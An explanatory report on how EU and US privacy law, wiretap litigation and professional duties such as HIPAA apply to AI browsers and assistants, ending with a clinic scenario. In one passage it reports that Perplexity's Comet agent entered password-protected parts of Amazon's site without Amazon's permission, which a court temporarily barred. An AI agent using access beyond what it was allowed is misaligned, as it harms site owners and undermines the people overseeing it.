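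The colleague has the same rights but would struggle to use them. They would first have to find out that someone had summarised their email. The vendor would then have to search other people's conversations for the colleague's name, and it couldn't reveal so much that it harmed the user's privacy. Deleting the email also wouldn't change a model already trained on it. OpenAI states that it will consider requests to correct ChatGPT's answers in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models".

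OpenAI processes European users' data on servers in the United States and elsewhere. The GDPR allows this if the European Commission has found that the country protects data adequately, or if the companies sign standard contractual clauses that the Commission has approved. For the United States, the Commission's 2023 decision covers companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Simmons & Simmons' *Data Protection Update* (2026) warns that a US Supreme Court ruling on the removal of Federal Trade Commission (FTC) members threatens the framework, because the FTC enforces companies' promises under it and the EU's decision relied on independent American oversight. If the framework no longer applied, vendors could switch to the standard clauses, but they would have to assess US surveillance law themselves.

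### Does the cookie rule cover page capture?

The ePrivacy Directive of 2002, known mainly for cookie banners, applies whenever a company stores information on a user's device or gains access to information already there, even if the information isn't personal. The company needs the user's consent unless the storage or access is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested, or serves only to transmit a communication.

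This rule very probably covers page capture. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, finalised guidelines on it in 2024. Under those guidelines, information held only briefly in a device's memory counts as stored, and using software to instruct the device to send information back counts as access. A vendor could reply that the user sends the page, much as someone attaches a file to an email. That argument is more convincing when the user, rather than the browser, picks the tab.

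| What the browser sends | Is separate consent likely to be necessary? |
|---|---|
| The inbox the user asked about | No, because the service can't work without it |
| Other open tabs that the browser selects | Probably, unless the question clearly needs them |
| Pages for a memory feature | No, if the user explicitly turned the feature on; otherwise yes |
| The address of a page when suggestions and the assistant are off, as in Kaul's test of Comet | Yes, unless another requested feature needs it |

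It is less clear whether the rule covers training. Summarising an inbox doesn't require training on it, so a vendor that captured the page for both purposes couldn't use the exception. The vendor would probably argue that training is a later use of data it already holds, and that only the GDPR covers such use. Neither the Court of Justice nor the EDPB has settled this for AI browsers.

The UK has an equivalent rule. BCLP's *EMEA Data Privacy, Digital and AI Round-Up* reports that the maximum fines for breaking it now match those under the UK GDPR, which are £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The previous maximum was £500,000.

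### The EDPB's opinion on training

The European Data Protection Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024, after Ireland's data protection authority asked how the GDPR applies to AI models. The Board accepted that a company can train on personal data under legitimate interests, but only after assessing the three conditions for that legal basis in its particular case. One important factor is what people could reasonably expect, given where the data came from and their relationship with the company. The Board suggested safeguards such as removing identifying details, leaving time between collecting data and training on it, and letting people opt out without giving a reason.

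The user might expect the vendor to train on the inbox if the vendor had explained this clearly, but the colleague, who has never dealt with the vendor, probably wouldn't.

The Board also found that a trained model is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in its training set, or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Companies must support this claim with evidence such as attack tests. If a model isn't anonymous, the GDPR still applies to it after training.

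An authority can fine a company that trained a model unlawfully, or order it to delete the data or, in serious cases, the model. Another company that deploys the model should check how the developer trained it. But if the developer makes the model truly anonymous afterwards, the original breach shouldn't affect later use. This gives developers a reason to remove personal data, but a company could also benefit from a model it trained unlawfully.

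The opinion does not cover special-category data, impact assessments or the compatibility of purposes, all of which are central to processing the contents of an inbox. The Dutch authority was blunter about training, concluding after a 2025 consultation that the "vast majority" of generative models fell short on lawfulness, according to PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a Trojan horse*.

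### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would loosen several of these rules. It included a new article confirming legitimate interests as a legal basis for developing and operating AI, a provision allowing sensitive data that appears incidentally in AI training, and a narrower definition of personal data.

Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supports both AI provisions. The argument for the sensitive-data provision is fairly strong, since any large collection of text will contain some health details and a developer can't get consent from everyone mentioned. The argument is weaker for inboxes, because they aren't a random sample of the web and a vendor can avoid the problem by not training on them.

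In April 2026, the member states rejected the new article on legitimate interests. Companies can still rely on the GDPR's existing provision, so the headline of Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* overstates the effect. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its full position on 21 October. That position keeps the current definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. It would also allow AI training on sensitive data with new safeguards. People would keep their right to object to training, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

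The Council also wants to keep the ePrivacy rule but allow more exceptions, including for security and audience measurement. Depending on the final wording, an AI browser might need consent less often for data it collects in the background.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to agree on its own position in February 2027, and the two institutions can negotiate only after that. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy, according to the privacy group noyb's *Ranking*.

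### The AI Act and the Digital Markets Act

The AI Act adds little protection for browsing context. It leaves the GDPR in place, and the Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software for choosing job applicants. A general browser assistant usually isn't high-risk. Parliament and the Council approved changes in June 2026 that give companies more time to meet the high-risk rules, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the main provisions as unchanged.

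Two duties under the EU AI Act are still relevant. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and, under the Commission's template, state whether they used people's interactions with their products. A user could learn from this that a vendor trains on chats, but not whether it used theirs. Providers must also make sure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system. This matters mainly to people such as a colleague who receives messages from a user's agent, since the user already knows the assistant is an AI.

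The Digital Markets Act could restrict Google more. It applies to companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers because of their size. Gatekeepers need a user's consent to combine personal data from a core service with data from their other services, and can't rely on contract or legitimate interests instead. If a user refuses, they can ask again only once a year. The Commission listed Chrome as a core service in 2023. The list didn't include AI assistants, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity weren't among the gatekeepers.

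Google's own notice groups Gemini in Chrome with the other Gemini apps and saves their activity together. This makes it hard for Google to argue that the Gemini side panel is part of Chrome and that no data passes between services. In Meta's case, the Cologne court took a narrower view of combining data, finding that putting data from two services into one training set doesn't count unless the company links data about the same person. A memory that connects someone's browsing with their chats would link data in this way.

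### What regulators have said about agents

The Spanish data protection authority has published the most detailed advice. Its guidance of 18 February 2026 is 81 pages long, according to Alston & Bird, and is for companies that build or use agents. According to Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR*, its recommendations include that companies work out who is controller and processor at each stage, keep an agent's memories for different purposes separate, and limit how many steps the agent can take.

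The guidance also includes a "rule of 2", which is the name of a security rule that an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of three abilities: reading untrusted content, accessing private data, and changing things or communicating with outsiders. An agent in a signed-in inbox has all three because it can read emails from strangers, access private messages and send replies. Following the rule would mean asking the user before sending each message or removing the agent's ability to send.

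Other regulators have been less specific. In February 2026 the Dutch authority warned against agents with broad access to a computer, such as the open-source OpenClaw. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a short commentary on agents in January, but its head has since called them a future concern, according to MLex's *Agentic AI a future problem, says UK data protection commissioner*. That seems late, since people in the UK can already install browser agents. The French authority contributed to an exploratory note in August.

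Existing investigations could still affect AI browsers. Oliveira and colleagues reported their findings about trackers on assistants' websites to the relevant data protection authorities. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is investigating whether X met its duties on lawful processing and impact assessments, but that case concerns sexualised images made with Grok.

### The Italian case against OpenAI

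The best-known European penalty against an AI assistant no longer stands. In November 2024, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. The Garante found, among other things, that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis for training before launching ChatGPT and had not notified the authority of a March 2023 data breach.

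On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's whole decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop system, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cases that affect several countries. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin company as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The court held that the Garante should then have transferred the case to Ireland.

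The Garante had sent Ireland only the violations it considered ongoing and kept those it considered to have ended. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion that pending cases move when a company sets up in the EU, unless an authority has already made a final decision.

In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations. However, *Establish, Then Escape?* argues that Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. If so, a company could launch a product from outside the EU, open an EU office once authorities started investigating, and avoid a penalty for the launch. That concern seems justified for violations that have ended, but Ireland can still examine how OpenAI handles data now. According to the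 Cross-Border Data Forum, the Garante had not decided whether to appeal when it received the ruling.

Under the one-stop-shop, the user in Germany can file a complaint about an inbox summary with a local authority, which would normally refer it to the Irish regulator if it concerned OpenAI. If the browser came from a company with no EU establishment, the German authority could investigate the complaint itself.

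## What do US law and professional duties require?

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. If the person with 40 emails in their inbox lived in California instead of Germany, their protection would depend mainly on the vendor's promises and on state law. Quinlan (2026) reported in September, in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, that Congress had considered three major privacy bills since 2022, most recently the SECURE Data Act, and passed none. At a hearing in June, Republicans argued for one national standard, while Democrats objected to replacing stronger state laws. One expert told Quinlan that the chance of a law passing by year's end was "vanishingly small".

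Clinics, schools, banks and law firms have stricter duties because they handle other people's records. An employee can breach those duties just by opening a patient's page while using the wrong AI account.

### Promises a vendor has to keep

The FTC, the main federal consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that harm. A vendor that promises little is therefore harder to pursue than one that breaks a clear promise.

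The FTC's 2024 case against Avast shows how this applies to browsing data. Avast advertised its antivirus software and browser extensions as protection against tracking, while a subsidiary sold its users' browsing records to more than 100 companies. Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million and to delete the records and any algorithms the subsidiary had built from them. A similar order could require an AI vendor to delete a model, which would achieve more than a user's request to delete a chat.

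The FTC might also take an interest in Comet, which sent Perplexity a page's address in Kaul's test despite the privacy settings. If those settings would lead a reasonable user to expect that the address would not be sent, the FTC could call them deceptive, even if Perplexity never stored the address.

Users can't sue under the FTC Act, and the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation. State attorneys general enforce similar laws.

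### State privacy and health-data laws

The California Consumer Privacy Act applies to most large companies that do business in the state. Californians can ask such a company for a copy of their data, have it corrected or deleted, and stop the company from selling it or sharing it for targeted advertising. The Act treats the contents of emails as sensitive unless the company is the intended recipient, so a colleague's message is sensitive data when an AI vendor reads it. People can limit some uses of sensitive data, but they can't stop a company from using it to provide the service they asked for. They can sue under the Act only over certain data breaches.

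California's rules on risk assessments took effect on 1 January 2026. A company that processes sensitive data must weigh the risks to consumers against the benefits, and has until the end of 2027 to do so for processing already under way. A vendor whose assistant reads inboxes would probably need an assessment.

A 2025 California law requires browsers, from 1 January 2027, to offer a setting that signals websites not to sell the user's data or share it for targeted advertising. Some browsers, including Firefox, already have this setting. The signal won't keep a page from the AI vendor, because sending the page to a model to answer a question isn't a sale. It could reduce how often assistants' websites send chat titles and addresses to advertising companies, provided those transfers count as selling or sharing.

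Washington's My Health My Data Act goes further on health. It covers health information that a company infers from other data, so it could apply to a vendor that inferred someone was pregnant from the pages they viewed about cheese, face cream and pillows. A company needs consent to collect more health data than the requested service requires. A vendor wouldn't need separate consent to explain a hospital letter, but it probably would to train a model on the letter. People in Washington can sue over violations.

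According to Quinlan, new general privacy laws take effect in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama in 2027 and in Vermont in 2028. Several other states have amended their laws, adding limits on matters such as sensitive inferences and outside companies that process data.

### Wiretap law and the browser

Lawyers now use wiretap laws written for telephones to challenge tracking code and AI assistants. The federal Wiretap Act bans intercepting the contents of a communication unless one party consents, and that consent doesn't count if the purpose of the interception is to commit another crime or civil wrong. The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) generally requires consent from everyone involved and lets people claim $5,000 per violation.

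The possible payouts have attracted many lawsuits. Fenwick's *California Legislature Passes SB 690* cites the sponsors of a reform bill, who counted nearly 4,000 CIPA lawsuits over website tracking, up from about 600 when they introduced the bill in 2025. The bill originally exempted tracking for ordinary business purposes. According to Goodwin's *California Curbs CIPA “Pen Register” Suits* (2026), a committee narrowed it in July 2026 to claims about pen registers, devices that record whom someone contacts but not what they say. GovBuddy's *SB 690* (2026) listed the bill as signed by 2 October. People can still sue over the contents of a page or chat.

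The case closest to an AI browser concerns Chrome. Google had told users that Chrome wouldn't send Google the personal information stored in the browser unless they turned on synchronisation. Some users who had left it off allege that Google received their browsing history anyway, through Chrome and Google's code on websites. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let their federal wiretap claim continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Google’s Motion to Dismiss* (2026), issued on 2 June.

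Google argued that the websites had consented by installing its code. Consent has to be actual, and the judge found nothing in the complaint showing that the sites knew about this collection. An AI browser's vendor would rely on the user's consent instead. That consent should be enough when the user asks a question about the open page, but the argument is much weaker for data the browser sends without being asked.

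Google also relied on an exception for communications providers acting in the ordinary course of business. The judge applied it only to interceptions that help transmit the message or happen incidentally during transmission. On that reading, the exception wouldn't cover an AI browser, because a page can load without a model processing it.

In January 2026, a federal judge in Illinois ruled more favourably for a vendor, RingCentral, whose software transcribed and analysed calls to dental clinics. The judge dismissed the claim because the AI analysis was essential to the service RingCentral sold (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026, *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*). An AI browser's vendor could argue the same, since reading pages is central to its product.

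Finally, Google argued that it had received only technical data, not the contents of communications, which are all the Act protects. The judge replied that full web addresses can reveal which document a person is viewing, so they can count as contents. This defence would be even harder to make if an AI browser sent the document itself.

In the order, the court decided only that the claim can proceed. The users have to pursue it individually because the court found that questions of consent would vary too much from person to person for a class action.

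### The lawsuit against Perplexity

On 31 March 2026, David Noel, a Utah man, sued Perplexity, Meta and Google in San Francisco on behalf of Perplexity's users, according to PPC Land's *Lawsuit claims Perplexity shared AI chat data with Google and Meta secretly* (2026). Noel had asked Perplexity's assistant for legal and financial advice. The complaint alleges that trackers on Perplexity's website sent full transcripts to Meta and Google, along with details such as users' email addresses. This allegedly happened even in Incognito mode, which told users that their chats would expire after 24 hours.

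The complaint treats Meta and Google as the eavesdroppers, since Perplexity was part of these conversations and is hard to accuse of eavesdropping on them. It accuses Perplexity of giving the two companies access in return for advertising and analytics benefits. It also includes claims of deceit, negligence and unfair competition. The plaintiff put the amount at stake at more than $5 million, which just over 1,000 violations would reach at $5,000 each.

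Batt (2026) argues in *As Companies Monetize AI, Courts Will Weigh In* that Perplexity could have avoided all of these claims by clearly asking users for permission. A general privacy policy might not be enough under CIPA, even if the user clicked "I agree".

Perplexity's communications chief told Redwood City Pulse (2026) that the company had "not been served any lawsuit that matches this description" and couldn't verify the claims. Noel withdrew the case on 1 May, before any defendant had responded to the substance of the complaint, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity data lawsuit dropped but the privacy questions remain* (2026). Noel kept the right to sue again but doesn't appear to have done so.

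No court has tested Noel's allegations. The tracker study by Oliveira and colleagues supports part of them, because Perplexity was sending chat addresses to Meta until three days after Noel sued. An address was enough to open a guest's chat, though sending one isn't the same as sending a transcript.

OpenAI faces a similar case. In a complaint filed in May, Amargo Couture alleges that ChatGPT sent questions about health and finances to Meta and Google, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Sued For Allegedly Disclosing Queries To Meta, Google* (2026). On 19 August, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes its argument that Couture had agreed to terms and a privacy policy that warn users about disclosure to third parties. OpenAI had added a specific notice about trackers to its policy four days earlier. Couture's visits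 predate that notice, so the older, vaguer wording matters more.

Courts may not accept that users agreed to terms they hardly noticed. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports an August ruling that Grok's sign-up and chat screens didn't make its terms reasonably conspicuous. The ruling concerned where the user could sue, but a vendor relying on similar screens to prove consent to data sharing could have the same problem.

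Two ChatGPT users also sued OpenAI over human review in September, alleging that it had misled them about privacy because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

### When the page contains someone else's message

Suppose a user in California asks an assistant to summarise an inbox that includes a colleague's email about depression. Under federal law, the user's consent is normally enough. The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) could require the colleague's consent too, but the colleague would find it difficult to make that claim. One part of CIPA covers messages in transit, but this email has already arrived. Another covers confidential communications, but California courts have often held that written online messages don't qualify because the recipient can easily keep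 or forward them.

The colleague would have a better claim if the assistant read the words as they arrived, for example from the live captions of a video call in a browser tab. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a pending lawsuit against Granola, which makes software that transcribes meetings from the user's microphone and speakers. Other participants see no sign of the software, and the plaintiff argues that people can't consent to a tool they don't know about.

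The plaintiff in the Granola case also argues that violating CIPA is itself the kind of wrong that cancels the user's consent under federal law. If courts accept this argument, one person's consent will protect vendors much less in states that require everyone to consent.

A vendor could reply that it is only a tool the user operates, like a tape recorder. Some judges reject this defence only if the vendor used the data for its own purposes, while others reject it if the vendor could have done so. In August 2025 a judge applied the second, stricter test to ConverseNow, whose AI takes restaurant orders by phone, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). Farley and Saladrigas report a similar ruling that November against Invoca, which analyses customers' calls to companies.

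A vendor that trains on consumer chats would probably fail both tests. Plaintiffs can also use its privacy policy as evidence against it. In a case against SoundHound, the plaintiff quotes the company's statement that it uses conversations to improve its services. Telling users about training helps a vendor show that those users consented, but it also helps the people those users write to show that the vendor is more than a tool.

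Anyone who sues also has to show that they were harmed. In *Thele v. Google*, two Gmail users sued Google for turning on Gemini's features by default. The judge dismissed the case on 7 July 2026 because they hadn't identified any personal data that Gemini actually read (Wen, 2026). The judge also refused to consider an order against Google, since the users could turn the features off. The users have since amended their complaint. A colleague who emailed them couldn't turn off Gemini in their accounts, so the judge's reason for refusing an order wouldn't apply, but the colleague would find it even harder to learn what Gemini had read.

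Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 because the agent in Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, was using Amazon's site without the company's permission. On 9 March 2026 a federal court temporarily barred the agent from the password-protected parts of the site. Perplexity appealed, arguing that the court had misapplied the federal anti-hacking law. If the ruling stands, the account holder's permission may not be enough for an agent to enter an account.

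### Duties to patients, students and clients

| Setting | Whom the rules bind | What they generally require before a page goes to an AI vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Health care (HIPAA) | Most clinics, hospitals and insurers, and their contractors | A business associate agreement, and no more information than the task needs |
| Education (FERPA) | Schools and colleges that receive federal education money | Consent from the parent or adult student, or a vendor that uses the records only for the school and under its direct control |
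| Finance (the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act) | Banks and many other financial firms | A contract that limits what the vendor does with customers' data, and checks on its security |
| Law (professional conduct rules) | Lawyers | Reasonable precautions, and in some cases the client's informed consent |

None of these rules stops people from sharing their own records. A patient can ask any assistant to explain a hospital bill, but HIPAA doesn't normally protect the vendor's copy, because the vendor is working for the patient, not the hospital. The patient has to rely on the vendor's promises and on state laws such as Washington's.

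A teacher who opens a gradebook with a consumer AI account would probably violate FERPA, the education privacy law, because the school has no control over what the vendor does with the grades. Parents can't sue under FERPA, but the government can withhold funding from the school. The bank rule is more permissive and lets a bank use an AI vendor to serve its customers without asking each one, as long as the contract restricts the vendor to that work.

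Lawyers have to protect nearly everything they learn while representing a client, far more than just privileged conversations. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association advised lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into an AI tool that learns from what it receives. A standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough. A browser assistant may pick up a client's file from the open tab, so a lawyer can enter client information without typing anything.

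A business associate agreement is a contract in which a vendor accepts HIPAA duties for the patient information it handles. The vendor must protect the information, report breaches, hold its subcontractors to the same terms, and return or destroy the data when the contract ends, if that is feasible. Federal regulators can then penalise the vendor directly. The agreement generally rules out using patients' records for the vendor's own purposes, but it may let the vendor remove identifying details and use what remains. A clinic that doesn't want its patients' records in training data, even without identifying details, should have that permission removed.

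### A clinic and its patient portal

Suppose a nurse at a small clinic that pays for Google Workspace wants to use Gemini in Chrome to summarise patients' messages and test results on the staff side of the patient portal. The clinic should refuse the request until Google confirms in writing that a business associate agreement covers this feature.

The clinic can't use consumer accounts because they come with no such agreement. That rules out Gemini for employees without a qualifying Workspace licence, so the administrator shouldn't grant them access. The clinic should also check its other settings. According to the May 2026 version of Google's administrator guide, Gemini in Chrome is allowed by default when nobody has set a policy.

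Google's promise not to train on business customers' data isn't a business associate agreement, and the guide doesn't mention HIPAA. These agreements usually list the products they cover, so one that names the Gemini app or Gmail may not cover the browser's side panel. The clinic would also have to check whether an agreement covers any extension or agent from another vendor. Anthropic advises users to keep Claude in Chrome away from health records.

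Even with the right agreement, the clinic is allowed to send only what the task requires. If the nurse asks about one patient while the portal shows a list of 30, the browser may send all 30 names. Opening the patient's record in a separate window with no other tabs would help.

HIPAA sets no maximum period for keeping the chats, so the clinic has to choose one. A very short period isn't always best, because a summary that staff use to decide on treatment may become part of the record that the patient has a right to see. The clinic should save that summary in the patient's chart before the chat expires.

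The training setting may confuse the administrator. One of Google's general AI policies has an option to allow features "without improving AI models", but for Gemini in Chrome this option has the same effect as the ordinary "allow" option, because the customer's contract determines whether Google can train on the data.

HIPAA also requires the clinic to record activity in systems that hold patient information. The portal's log will show that the nurse opened a record, but not that the browser copied it to a model. If an agent clicks through the portal in the nurse's session, its actions may look like the nurse's own in the log. The clinic therefore also needs logs from the AI vendor and someone to review them.

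If the clinic blocks the portal's address, Gemini's side panel in Chrome might still read the portal. Google's guide describes lists of allowed and blocked sites for the agent, auto browse, which wasn't yet available to managed users in May, but it gives no such list for the side panel. It is more reliable to turn off Gemini in Chrome for everyone who works with patient records, and to check the next day that it is gone, since changes can take up to 24 hours.

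The clinic also has to keep its rules up to date. When OpenAI closed Atlas, it advised workplace administrators to check whether staff could use the replacement desktop app and Chrome extension, and to update any internal guidance that mentioned Atlas. A policy that banned only Atlas would have become obsolete on 9 August.

Even with a vendor agreement, the clinic would need the patient's consent in California and other states with similar laws if the nurse used the assistant during a video appointment. Farley and Saladrigas describe California lawsuits in which patients allege that AI tools recorded their medical visits without consent, and that the tools' notes included false statements that they had agreed.

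Personal accounts are the hardest to control. If a receptionist signs in to the portal at home, the clinic's browser settings may not apply, and a consumer assistant could read every page. The clinic can prevent this by allowing only its own managed computers to reach the portal.

Otherwise, each page sent to a consumer account counts as a breach unless the clinic can show a low probability that the information was compromised. If the receptionist summarised 15 different patients' pages a day, the number of working days needed to reach 500 patients would be

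500 / 15 ≈ 33.3.

On the 34th day, the breach would become large enough that the clinic would have to report it to the federal health department within 60 days of discovering it, instead of in a yearly report. The clinic would have to notify the patients in either case.
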